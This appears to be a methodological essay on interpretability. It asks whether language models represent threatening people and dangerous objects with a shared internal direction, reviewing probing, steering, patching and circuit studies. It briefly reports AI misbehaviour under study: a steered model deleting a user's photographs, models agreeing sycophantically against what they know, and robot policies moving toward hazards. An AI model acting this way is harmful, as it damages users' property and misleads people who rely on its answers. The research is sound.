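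Another dataset used prompts that instructed the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the user's instructions and counted as the lie. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth, meaning it tended to rate false statements as more truthful than true ones. An equivalent test for threat would use a bodyguard who is ready to kill to protect Anna. He is violent but no threat to her, so a person probe that gives him a high score is probably detecting violence rather than a threat to her.

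### What a joint probe can show

The joint probe that revealed a general truth direction also worked on statements made under instructions to be dishonest. With only two kinds of threat, a successful joint probe would be much weaker evidence of a shared direction. Suppose that person threat and object danger lie along perpendicular directions, and that each direction separates its own sentences by 4 standard deviations. A joint probe halfway between them would still separate both kinds by 4/√2 = 2.83 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.98. With eight perpendicular signals, the AUROC would fall to 0.84.

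A joint probe is therefore better evidence when it covers many kinds of threat, and better still when it works on a kind that was missing from its training data. An experimenter could train it on poisoners, burglars, hot oil and loose bolts, then test it on an escaped guard dog. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be a blend of specific ones.

### Extracting common directions first

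Stratified INLP has two stages. In the first, the experimenter trains a probe on all domains, removes its direction from the activations, and repeats this several times. The removed directions are the common ones. In the second, the experimenter applies INLP to each domain separately, using the activations without the common directions. The first common direction classified between 85% and 100% of statements correctly, depending on the domain.

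Ying and colleagues also had to remove directions that only some of the domains shared before they could get the domain-specific directions of the second stage. The main text lists 14 removed directions in all, while a caption in the appendix gives 21. The number matters because removing more directions may make the remaining ones look more specific.

The procedure gives a misleading result when it is applied only to people and objects. Suppose the experimenter removes common directions until no joint probe can detect threat. By the LEACE theorem, the average for all threatening sentences then equals the average for all safe ones. If there are as many sentences about people as about objects, what remains of d(person) and d(object) must sum to zero, so the two remainders point in exactly opposite directions. A new person probe will therefore rank dangerous objects below safe ones, however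 the model represents them.

Testing more kinds of threat makes this artefact smaller. With six kinds whose remainders have equal lengths, the remainders still add up to zero, but the average cosine between any two is only −0.2. The guard dog, the drunk driver and the cut brake cable can each supply an additional kind, and so could disease.

### Erasing one kind at a time

Ying and colleagues also used LEACE to remove everything that linearly predicted one kind of truth, then trained new probes on the altered activations. Probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on the kinds they were trained on. As expected, they fell to chance on the erased kind, but they also stopped transferring between some pairs of the remaining kinds. In a simple model the researchers fitted to this pattern, most of the truth information lay in directions shared by three to six kinds of truth, and few directions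 were fully general or fully specific.

This test works even with only two kinds of threat. The experimenter erases object danger from all the activations, using only the labels of the sentences about objects, and then trains a new probe to detect hostile people. The new probe should fail if the model has a single threat signal, and work as well as before if it has two separate ones. If the two signals share a common part but each also has a specific part, the probe's score would drop, though perhaps by very little. In the first worked example, where the threat directions had a cosine of 0.36, projecting out the object direction reduces the best separation between hostile and harmless people from 5 standard deviations to 4.66. AUROC would barely change, so the experimenter should report the separation itself or use sentences that are hard to classify.

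### Before and after assistant training

The arrangement of truth directions also depended on post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed the same drop in similarity, but only with stronger regularisation. Ying and colleagues think this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

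Safety training could have a similar effect on threat, because it deals much more with people who want to do harm than with dangerous objects such as frayed cables. An experimenter should therefore compare d(person) with d(object) in both the base and chat versions of the same model. If they diverge only in the chat version, post-training probably caused the separation.

When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions, most of the specific truth directions raised the log probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, by 0.05 on average. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, and factual questions favour directions learned from facts. Still, a direction that detects every kind of threat may not be one that the model uses.

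### Separating pain from fear

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, faced a very similar problem. They wanted a direction for pain, not for bad experiences in general, and looked for it in 25 open models. Their main dataset had 200 sentences in ten categories. Five described kinds of pain, from injury to humiliation. The other five, which each had something in common with pain, were fear, negative emotion, things going badly in the world, bodily sensation without pain, and plain statements.

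The pain directions were computed by subtracting the average for all five control categories from the average for the pain sentences, then removing the main axes of variation among the controls that together accounted for half of the variance. In the naturally worded set, these directions separated pain from the controls with AUROCs of 0.93 to 1.00.

The overlap with other bad states depended heavily on what the researchers subtracted.

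| Average cosine with the pain direction | Controls subtracted | Neutral sentences subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Negative emotion | 0.21 | 0.77 |

Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that the figures in the first column are low partly because the controls included the fear and negative-emotion sentences. The figures in the second column may be somewhat too high because all the directions share one neutral baseline.

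The partial cosine measures how similar two directions are after a third is removed from both. Under the neutral baseline, fear and negative emotion have a cosine of 0.66. Removing the negative-emotion direction from pain and fear reduces the cosine between them from 0.58 to about 0.15. This result is approximate because the inputs are averages over models, but it suggests that most of what pain and fear have in common is general negativity. The same could easily be true of hostile people and dangerous objects.

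In the threat experiment, hostile people and dangerous objects must never serve as controls for each other. Subtracting one from the other would push their directions apart regardless of how the model represents them. The controls should include unpleasantness, agitation and neutral events, and the experimenter should report the cosine both with and without the unpleasant controls.

Tagliabue and colleagues also wrote sentences about people who are injured but feel nothing. These scored below the pain sentences in every model but above all the other controls, so the direction responds a little to injury itself. Similar sentences for threat would describe a danger that can't harm anyone, such as a tiger behind thick glass or an enemy of Anna's who died last spring.

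Two directions are also likely to be distinct if they respond to different situations. In test conversations, activation along the pain direction was +0.43 standard deviations when a user insulted or rejected the model and −0.60 when the user was suffering. Activation along the fear direction was higher when the user was suffering (+0.38) than when the user insulted or rejected the model (+0.16). Threats to shut the model down scored +0.70 on fear and +0.23 on pain. The conversations differed in topic as well as in whether the model or the user was the target, so topic may explain part of the contrast. Rewriting some of the insults so that users aimed them at themselves cut the rise in pain scores above neutral conversations by about half.

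Steering gave further evidence that pain differs from sadness, the control that still overlapped with it most (a cosine of 0.38). A fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had to choose between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a lamp. It deleted the photographs 83% of the time when steered with the pain direction, 10% with sadness, 7% with fear and never without steering. Removing the pain direction had no noticeable effect in 24 of the 25 models, but this is weak evidence because the models had shown little distress to begin with.

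### Is danger a basic dimension of meaning?

The tests so far treat valence and arousal as basic and danger as something extra. Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues (2026), in *Ousiometrics*, argue that danger is one of the basic dimensions. They analysed ratings of about 20,000 English words for valence, arousal and dominance (how powerful or in control something is). Psychologists have long treated these as three independent dimensions, but in the ratings they were correlated, with valence and dominance at 0.49. A standard decomposition showed that 91% of the variation lay in a plane, whose main axes the researchers interpreted as goodness and aggression. Rotating these axes by 45 degrees gave one axis from weak to powerful and another from safe to dangerous:

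danger ≈ −0.72 × valence + 0.69 × arousal + 0.04 × dominance

"Murderer" scored among the highest on danger, and "earthquake" and "toxic" also scored high. Human ratings of single words therefore put dangerous people and dangerous things at the same end of one axis.

The argument for the rotated axes is based on how often people use words. In seven collections of text, including Jane Austen's novels, Wikipedia and Twitter, the distribution of words in use lined up better with the power and danger axes than with the goodness and aggression axes. Safe words were consistently more common than dangerous ones, with no such bias between weak and powerful words.

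But nobody rated the words for danger. The researchers named the axis after looking at the words at its ends, and axes for goodness and aggression describe the same plane equally well. The rotation also reintroduces a correlation of −0.22 between the two axes.

If danger in a language model were just this combination, removing valence and arousal would remove nearly all of it, since by the formula they make up 99.8% of the axis's squared length. A partial cosine near zero would then be uninformative, because the procedure would have deleted what it was meant to isolate. The best check is to score sentences about things that are unpleasant and agitated but harmless, such as a man screaming at the referee after his team has lost, or a smoke alarm with a flat battery that shrieks all night. If these sentences score as high as real threats along the shared direction, the formula describes the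 model well. If real threats score clearly higher, the model represents something about danger that the formula leaves out.

There are good reasons to expect a difference. People in stories mourn after a bereavement and run from a gas leak, so telling the two apart helps a model predict text, even though both are terrible. Ratings of isolated words also can't capture danger that depends on a combination, such as a knife within a child's reach.

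Some experiments on fear suggest the same thing, but their controls are often too weak to rule out an effect of general badness. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) took a fear direction from emotional images that showed no structural damage and added it to a model that inspects photographs of buildings after earthquakes. The share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged rose from 27.0% to 75.7%, while a happiness direction and a random direction had no significant effect. Neither control tests whether other negative emotions would have the same effect as fear, which could be tested with a direction for sadness or disgust.

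The strongest objection to separating danger from valence is that danger is the prospect of something bad, so a signal with all the badness removed may no longer represent danger. But "bad" can describe either the current scene or the expected outcome. When guests at a pleasant dinner are about to drink poisoned wine, only the expected outcome is bad. To test whether people and objects share a danger signal, an experimenter should remove the unpleasantness of the scene but keep the badness of the expected outcome. The valence direction should therefore come from sentences in which the bad thing has already happened and nothing worse is expected.

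## Testing whether the model uses the shared part

Even if d(person) and d(object) still overlap after we remove valence and arousal, the model may not use that overlap, because a direction that a probe reads well can have no effect on later layers.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) traces the standard test for whether a model uses a property back to Elazar and colleagues. In 2021 they used a probe to find a property's direction, removed that direction and measured how much the model's performance changed. They found that how well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the property mattered to the model's performance.

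### Why a readable direction may have little effect

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the effect of a small push along a direction into three factors. For threat, let q be the total probability that the model gives to words of warning as its next word. Adding a short vector v to the activation changes q by approximately

change in q ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

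The matrix J converts a small change in the activation into changes in the scores of all possible next words, and r is 1 for a warning word and 0 for any other word. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. Shafran and Geva call σ(Jv) capacity. It measures how much the push changes the output overall. Responsiveness, σ(r), measures how easily the probability of a warning can change in this context. Alignment, the correlation, measures how far the change in output favours warnings over other words.

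They measured these factors for 50 concepts in four models. Low capacity cut the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. When alignment was low, steering towards a concept made the model express it less.

Responsiveness could easily distort a comparison between people and things. Because r is always 0 or 1, σ(r) equals √(q(1 − q)). If warnings have a probability of 50% in a crime scene and 1% in a kitchen scene, σ(r) is 0.5 in the crime scene and about 0.1 in the kitchen scene. Other things being equal, the same push would raise the probability of a warning five times as much in the crime scene, only because warnings were already more likely there. Measuring the change in log-odds, log(q / (1 − q)), removes most of this effect. Choosing scenes with similar starting probabilities also helps.

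Alignment varies between contexts too. Shafran and Geva calculated which direction would best promote a given concept in each of several contexts. In most of the models, the cosine between these directions stayed below 0.2, and a direction taken from another context had at most 40% of the alignment of the context's own direction. A person direction may therefore have little effect on judgements of objects only because the scenes differ. Steering road scenes with a direction from kitchen hazards shows how much of the effect is lost when the scene changes.

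The best direction for reading a property also tends to differ from the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a series of directions that runs from linear discriminant analysis to the difference of means:

w(λ) ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here I is the identity matrix, and a larger λ brings w closer to the difference of means. They tested the series for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of means in all six combinations of model and concept, and in 59 of 60 combinations when they also varied the layer.

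How much this matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the model's answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did, but for sentiment it changed them about as much (99–111%). The earlier example with two correlated entries suggests why a probe can work poorly for changing the model's answers. The probe's weights in that example, proportional to (1, −0.8), include the second entry only to cancel variation due to action. A push of length 1 along those weights moves the activation just 0.78 along the difference of means, and 0.62 along an entry unrelated to threat.

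Shafran and Geva improved steering with probes by training them only on high-capacity directions. The median improvement was between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, while median accuracy at detecting the concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. For the threat experiment, the difference of means is simpler for steering, and ordinary probes can still measure transfer.

A probe's confidence on a scene doesn't predict whether steering will affect that scene either. In a medical model, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation between the probe's confidence on a question and the effect of steering on the answer (r = −0.002). The consistency of the training pairs is a more useful predictor. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that steering was more reliable for behaviours whose training pairs all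 differed in roughly the same direction. If the pairs about people differ more consistently than the pairs about things, d(person) may steer the model more effectively for that reason alone. Steering can also push some examples the wrong way while the average moves the right way, so experimenters should report how many scenes moved in each direction.

### Changing one direction and measuring both judgements

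In cross-steering, the experimenter adds d(person) while the model processes scenes about people and scenes about things, then does the same with d(object). Cross-ablation removes each direction in turn. Steering works best on safe scenes, where the model's judgement of danger can rise, and ablation works best on threatening scenes, where it can fall. None of the scenes should have been used to find either direction.

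Three outcomes are worth measuring:

- Ratings: the model rates from 0 to 10 how much danger Anna is in.
- Warnings: the model writes advice to Anna, and a warning counts only if it names the actual source of danger. Otherwise a direction that merely fills the text with "careful" would pass.
- Approach or avoid: the model chooses whether Anna should enter the room or stay out.

The questions must be worded so that "No" means "stay out" in half of them and "go in" in the other half. Otherwise a direction that favours the word "No", as the refusal direction did in the test by Zhao and colleagues, would look like avoidance. Some dangers also require someone to move closer, such as a stove that has to be turned off. Each scene with a threatening person must therefore be paired with a dangerous-object scene in which the same action is right. For example, Anna should step out of a lift if it is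 overloaded or if a man is waiting inside to attack her.

The controls are a random direction, a valence direction and a general caution direction. The caution direction can come from sentences about careful and careless behaviour in harmless situations, such as checking the spelling of a name twice or not at all. If the caution direction raises danger ratings as much as d(person) does, the effect of d(person) may come from general caution rather than from a representation of threat.

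All the directions need comparable strengths. Sadeghi and Becker matched theirs by the disturbance they caused on unrelated text:

K = average over neutral sentences of Σ p₀ log(p₀ / p₁)

where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of each possible next word without and with steering, and the sum runs over all words. They also showed why a random direction is necessary. On trivia questions where the model gave varying wrong answers, steering towards "unknown" raised the rate of "I don't know" by 18–44 percentage points, but a random direction still raised it by 1–9 points. When the wrong answers were consistent, steering towards "unknown" added only 2–5 points. Ambiguous scenes, such as the one with the man holding a knife in Anna's kitchen, would probably also yield to almost any push.

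Strong steering can ruin the text while producing a near-perfect score on the probe. *RAPTOR* (2026) describes experiments that pushed activations until a probe was about 99.99% certain of the target concept. The median steering strength was between about 4 and 12, depending on the setting, but the largest was 249. A language model judged the outputs blind, discarding the invalid ones before rating the rest. The threat experiment needs the same check, with the number of discarded outputs reported for each condition. If steering with d(object) ruins half of the crime scenes, the remaining half is no longer comparable with the other conditions.

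### What a double dissociation looks like

Suppose a model rates threatening scenes 6 points higher than matched safe scenes, both for people and for objects. The table shows how much of that gap each ablation removes. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Direction removed | Points lost, people | Points lost, things |
|---|---|---|
| Person threat | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Object danger | 0.4 | 3.6 |
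| Valence | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| General caution | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first two rows form a double dissociation, because each ablation damages one judgement and largely spares the other. If judgements of people were easier to disrupt, that could explain a selective effect of the person direction alone, but not why removing the object direction does more damage to judgements of things. The size of the dissociation is (4.0 − 0.4) + (3.6 − 0.5) = 6.7 points, and both differences must be clearly above zero. All four numbers would be about equal if the model used a single common signal. If it used a common part as well as specific parts, the off-diagonal numbers (0.4 and 0.5 here) might instead be around 1.5, well above those in the rows for valence and caution.

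Two directions that the model uses independently will still produce cross-effects unless they are perpendicular. Suppose the model's object judgement depends on how far the activation lies along d(object), and the cosine between the two directions is c. Adding d(person) then moves the object judgement c times as far as adding an equally long piece of d(object) would, while removing d(person) reduces the object signal by a fraction c². With a cosine of 0.42, as in the earlier invented results, the cross-effect is 42% for steering and 18% for ablation. The same two directions can therefore look shared in one experiment and separate in the other. In the table, things lose 0.5 points when the person direction is removed, which is 14% of the 3.6 they lose when their own direction is removed. A cosine of 0.37 would produce that effect by itself.

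The experimenter can isolate the specific part of d(person) by subtracting its component along d(object), and vice versa. If the model has separate signals, each specific part should shift only its own judgement. A common part is harder to isolate. The sum of the two directions contains both, so it would shift both judgements even if the directions had nothing in common. A better candidate is a direction estimated from other threats, such as the guard dog and the drunk driver, with valence removed. If that direction shifts ratings of hostile people and of hot oil more than the controls do, the model probably has a common signal that can influence both.

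But even if changing the signal changes the output, that doesn't show that the model normally relies on it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes a control handle, which experimenters can use to change the output, from a variable that the model uses to compute its answer. Ablation comes closer to testing whether the model uses the signal, but it can miss a signal of which the model has a second copy, and it can cause unrelated damage. In the medical model, erasing the target concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, apparently because the concept shared directions with information that the model needed for its answers. Experimenters should therefore also test the ablated model on tasks unrelated to danger.

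### Internal sensitivity without avoidance

Researchers can use robots to measure approach and avoidance as movements rather than words. In *Beyond Behaviour*, Vo and Phung (2026) studied three models that turn camera images and instructions into robot arm movements. They used about 1,500 videos in which a household robot does harm, with incidents ranging from a dropped mug to a kitchen fire and a stabbing. The models received one frame at a time, always with the instruction "complete the household task".

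To measure internal sensitivity, Vo and Phung calculated how unusual each change in the activations was, compared with changes between calm frames. In the parts of the models that process images and language, this measure rose as the harm approached and peaked when it became visible. It rose less in the part that generates actions. Vo and Phung then rebuilt the positions of the gripper and the danger in a simulator and checked where the model's first movement would take the gripper:

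approach = reduction in distance to the danger / distance moved

A value of 1 means movement straight towards the danger, and −1 means movement straight away from it. The robot's first movements were mostly towards the danger in five of the six combinations of model and video collection. In the sixth, it moved towards the danger, away from it and sideways about equally often.

Both results have possible explanations other than a model that detects danger and ignores it. Fires and falling mugs change the image a lot, and when Vo and Phung compared only frames with similar amounts of motion and visual change, the internal difference shrank to about a third of its size. They also didn't measure first movements in calm scenes. The gripper may have been heading for the mug or the stove anyway, because the robot's task was there.

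The study can't compare person threat with object danger either, since the people in the videos are victims. But with two changes, the design would suit the threat experiment. Every dangerous scene would need a safe version with the same layout, and the experimenter would add or remove d(person) and d(object) to see whether the first movement changes direction.

### Swapping activations between matched sentences

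Steering can create activations that no real sentence would produce. Activation patching avoids this by copying activations from one sentence to another. The experimenter runs the model on the sentence about the loose shelf above the cot, followed by a question about danger, and saves the activations. The model then processes the sentence about the loose drawer beneath the cot, but with the activation at one token and one layer replaced by the saved one. The effect is

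recovered = (m(patched) − m(safe)) / (m(dangerous) − m(safe))

where m is the log-odds of the answer "dangerous" over "safe". If m is −2 for the drawer, 3 for the shelf and 2 after patching (all invented), the patch recovers 4/5, or 80%, of the difference.

Repeating this for every token and layer produces a map of which ones carry the information the judgement depends on. In the earliest layers, patching the words "shelf" and "above" recovers nearly the whole effect, since it amounts to changing the sentence back. In later layers the effect should move to the final tokens, and the attention heads that move it are candidates for the mechanism. The sentences about Paul, who changed Anna's pills because he either hoped or feared she would die, give a second map. The two sentences in each pair must have the same number of tokens, or their positions won't correspond.

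Patches between the two kinds of threat test for a common signal more directly. Copying a whole activation from the sentence about Paul into the scene with the oil would bring Paul along with it. The experimenter can instead copy only the component along the candidate common direction u:

h′ = h + (u · h* − u · h)u

Here h is the activation for the oil and h* is the activation for Paul. If the model uses u for both judgements, a value from a hostile Paul should make it judge a covered, cold pan to be more dangerous, and a value from a harmless Paul should make it judge the burning oil to be safer.

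Patching one part at a time takes a separate run for each part. The five models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, few enough to patch individually, but at least 229,376 MLP neurons. Attribution patching estimates every neuron's effect at once. It multiplies the difference in each neuron's activation between the two sentences by the gradient of m, which measures how sensitive the answer is to that neuron. The estimate assumes that effects are roughly linear, so the experimenter should confirm the largest estimated effects with actual patches.

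This method produced the closest existing result to a double dissociation between person threat and object danger. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. Nine of the tasks involved social reasoning, such as inferring emotions and beliefs, and nine involved physical reasoning, such as judging whether an object would float. For each task, they found the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effects, then replaced their activations while the model worked on another task.

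| Neurons disrupted | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |

The last column also includes language and formal reasoning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of social neurons on physical tasks. Differences in vocabulary probably don't explain the pattern, because GPT-2, an older model that can't solve the reasoning tasks, didn't have separate sets of neurons for them.

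None of the tasks compared threats. A model may well need its social neurons to infer that Paul wants Anna dead and its physical neurons to infer that the shelf will fall. Disrupting either set would then impair one kind of threat judgement, even if both conclusions later fed into the same danger signal. To test for that signal, the experimenter should intervene in later layers, after the model has inferred the situation, or use sentences that state the threat outright.

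### Comparing whole circuits

The same attribution scores can rank the connections between components, and the highest-scoring connections for a task make up its estimated circuit. In an invented example, a model has 10,000 connections, and the experimenter keeps the top 200 for judging people and the top 200 for judging things. The two sets share 80 connections. Two random sets of 200 would share about 200 × 200 / 10,000 = 4, with a standard deviation of about 2.

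That is far above chance, but this estimate of chance is too low if important connections cluster in certain layers. If they all lay in one fifth of the model, random sets drawn from that fifth would share 20. For this reason, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which compares the attention heads behind flattery and lying, also uses a chance level that accounts for which layers the heads are in.

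A more serious problem is that any two tasks with similar prompts need much of the same machinery, because for both, the model has to process the sentence, find the question and produce one of the allowed answers. An unrelated task in the same format, such as judging whether the scene is indoors, gives a baseline for this overlap. If the indoor task shares 70 connections with each threat task, then the 80 that the threat tasks share with each other are only 10 more than they would share without any common danger signal.

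The experimenter should also check which connections overlap. If 60 of the 80 connections shared by the two threat tasks also belong to the indoor circuit, the other 20 are the candidates for a common danger circuit. Using several different control tasks would probably reduce that number further.

Li and Subramani found this problem in real circuits. They compared six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. Removing the attention heads and MLP blocks in another task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as removing those in the task's own circuit. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Earlier studies had often taken such overlap as evidence of a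 common algorithm. Merullo and colleagues did so in 2024, for example, after finding that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their attention heads.

Li and Subramani got a different answer when they looked at individual neurons. Removing a task's own neurons lowered performance by 27–29 points more than removing another task's. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example. A study of threat could therefore find a common circuit among components and separate circuits among neurons in the same model. Circuits usually overlap less when researchers count connections rather than components, as *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports for models that grade text.

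The highest realistic overlap is also well below 100%. A common measure of overlap is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either, which is 80/320, or 0.25, in the example. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports averages of 0.30–0.66 between circuits for variants of the same task. Changing the method has an even larger effect. In Li and Subramani's data, the component circuits that two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while those that one of the methods found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Both threat circuits therefore have to come from the same method.

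Testing one task's circuit on the other task is more informative than counting shared connections, because counting gives every connection equal weight. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) describes the procedure. For threat, the model processes a sentence about a dangerous object while the connections in the person circuit keep their normal values and all the others take theirs from the safe twin. The score is the recovered fraction from the patching formula.

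With the same invented values of −2 for safe and 3 for dangerous, suppose the object circuit brings m to 2.5, the person circuit to 1 and the indoor circuit to 0. They recover 90%, 60% and 40% of the difference. The person circuit recovers two-thirds as much as the object circuit, and the indoor circuit less than half as much. This is much clearer evidence for something specific to danger than the comparison of 80 connections with 70.

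Kisako and colleagues used both measures on arithmetic and grammar in five models. The circuits overlapped little and mostly failed on each other's tasks. They warn that low overlap alone doesn't prove independence, since a few shared connections may account for much of the performance on several tasks. A circuit that is too large can also make two tasks look alike. When they kept a fixed 2.5% of connections, the circuit for spelling out a sum in words could also solve sums reasonably well in one model. Keeping only as many connections as each task needed reduced this transfer.

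The last step is to disable the 20 connections that only the two threat tasks share. If they carry a common danger signal, the model's threat judgements of both people and objects should get worse, while the indoor task should be nearly unaffected. Disabling 20 random connections from the same layers would show how much damage to expect from losing any 20.

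## Results that point to a shared danger signal

The oldest evidence for a general danger signal comes from word embeddings, which predate large language models. An embedding gives each word one fixed list of numbers, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. "Knife" therefore has the same numbers in a sentence about buttering toast as in one about a stabbing, so an embedding can reflect only how dangerous a thing usually is.

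### A line from "safe" to "dangerous"

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, looked for scales of size, cost, danger and other properties in GloVe, an embedding trained on about 42 billion words of web text. Their danger scale is the direction from words for safety to words for danger, and a word's score is its projection onto that direction. *Semantic Projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, lists the safety words as "safe", "harmless" and "calm" and the danger words as "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening". The researchers averaged the nine differences between a danger word and a safety word, which is the same as subtracting the mean of the three safety words from the mean of the three danger words.

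The researchers tested 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals and danger. For each combination, 25 people rated every item on a sliding scale. The median correlation between the ratings and the embedding's scores was 0.47. The embedding put 65% of pairs of items in the same order as the raters did, compared with 50% for guessing. Its danger scores correlated with the ratings in every category tested for danger, whereas its intelligence scores did so in only some categories.

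Nobody had fitted the danger line to any of these categories, so its success in several of them is a kind of transfer. It suggests that different kinds of dangerous things share a pattern of word use in ordinary text. But the pattern may partly reflect mood, because "calm" is the opposite of "agitated" as much as of "dangerous", and "deadly" conveys unpleasantness as well as danger.

The study also never rated people and objects on one scale. Its nine categories included professions (such as "soldier" and "thief") and weather phenomena (such as "tornado"), but each group of raters judged one category at a time, and the researchers calculated each correlation within one category. So the results can't show whether a thief scores higher or lower than a tornado. A danger scale for professions would also be ambiguous, because "dangerous" can mean a risk to the worker, as in firefighting, rather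 than a threat from the worker.

### Firearms, tigers and zebras

A fixed line may miss dangerous things that have little else in common. Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, instead trained classifiers on word2vec embeddings. They started with lists of properties that people had named for everyday concepts, then added harmless examples and further judgements from online raters, which gave them 177 dangerous words and 104 harmless ones.

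The classifiers were compared with a method that relies on general similarity, which averages the vectors of the known dangerous words and labels the words nearest to that average as dangerous. If a classifier does much better than this method, it must be using something more specific than overall resemblance.

The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged words that have the property) and recall (the share of words with the property that the method flags). The last column shows the score for answering "yes" for every word, calculated from the group sizes.

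| Property | Nearest neighbours | Logistic regression | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is dangerous | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Kills | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Is yellow | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Is made of wood | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The nearest-neighbour method mostly found weapons, but the classifiers also labelled the rhinoceros, cocaine, oxycodone and hepatitis C as dangerous, and the giraffe and the zebra as harmless. A small neural network did not label "imitation pistol" as dangerous. One would expect such varied results if the embedding had a general danger signal.

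But the score of 0.88 is only modestly above the 0.77 that a classifier would get by calling everything dangerous. Sommerauer and Fokkens attribute the high score for wood to the negative examples, many of which were animals and food, so the classifier could do well by telling those categories apart from the rest. The danger classifier may have used a similar shortcut. The researchers tested one word at a time and trained on all the others, so when the test word was "cocaine", the training data still included other drugs. The classifier could have learned that drugs, weapons and large wild animals are dangerous without finding anything these groups share. Training on weapons and drugs and testing on animals would rule this out, and Sommerauer and Fokkens planned to hold out whole categories in later work.

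None of the dangerous examples they discuss is a person. The same method could test transfer from things to people by comparing words like "arsonist" and "poisoner" with words like "librarian" and "plumber", though only for people whose job title or crime shows that they are dangerous.

### How the danger scale depends on the training text

*Semantic projection* used the same line for every category. *Context Matters* (Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues, 2019) compared this approach with building a separate line for each category from examples. It tested both on ten animals and ten vehicles, which people had rated for danger in separate sets. The general line ran between adjectives. The line for animals ran from three harmless animals to three dangerous ones, none of them among the ten test animals, and the line for vehicles was built the same way from vehicles.

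They also varied the text from which the embedding learned. The table gives the correlations with the danger ratings.

| Training text | Animals, general line | Animals, animal line | Vehicles, general line | Vehicles, vehicle line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature articles (70 million words) | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Transport articles (50 million words) | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| All of English Wikipedia (2 billion words) | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

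The general line is the relevant one for a shared signal, because the same line is used for animals and vehicles. It predicted both sets of ratings fairly well when the embedding was trained on all of Wikipedia, but poorly when it was trained on articles about one subject. One possible reason is that an embedding learns a general sense of "dangerous" only from text that applies the word to many kinds of things. If so, large language models would be more likely to have a shared signal, since they learn from even more varied text. But all of Wikipedia is also about 30 to 40 times larger than either small collection, so these results don't show whether variety or size made the difference.

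The vehicle results are also evidence against a purely general signal. The vehicle line did better than the general line with every training text, so some of what makes a vehicle seem dangerous is probably specific to vehicles. Scoring the vehicles on the animal line would have been the most useful test, because that would be transfer in the strict sense.

These figures are all imprecise because each set has only ten items. With ten items, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.68 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. The difference between 0.52 and 0.58 is therefore too small to interpret, and even the difference between 0.37 and 0.68 could be due to chance.

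The danger axis of Dodds and colleagues places words for people and objects on the same scale. "Toy" scores −0.34 and "jailer" scores 0.32. However, "obligation" scores 0.28, the same as "antagonist", and "protocol" scores 0.25, so the axis does not measure the chance of getting hurt. The scores also come from people, which means they describe the language that a model learns from rather than the model.

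### Fear in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best evidence for a shared danger signal in a large language model is that directions for fear respond to both threatening people and dangerous objects. To find the "afraid" direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics in which a character is afraid, and did the same for 170 other emotions. They averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions from the average for the fear stories, and removed from the result the main axes along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

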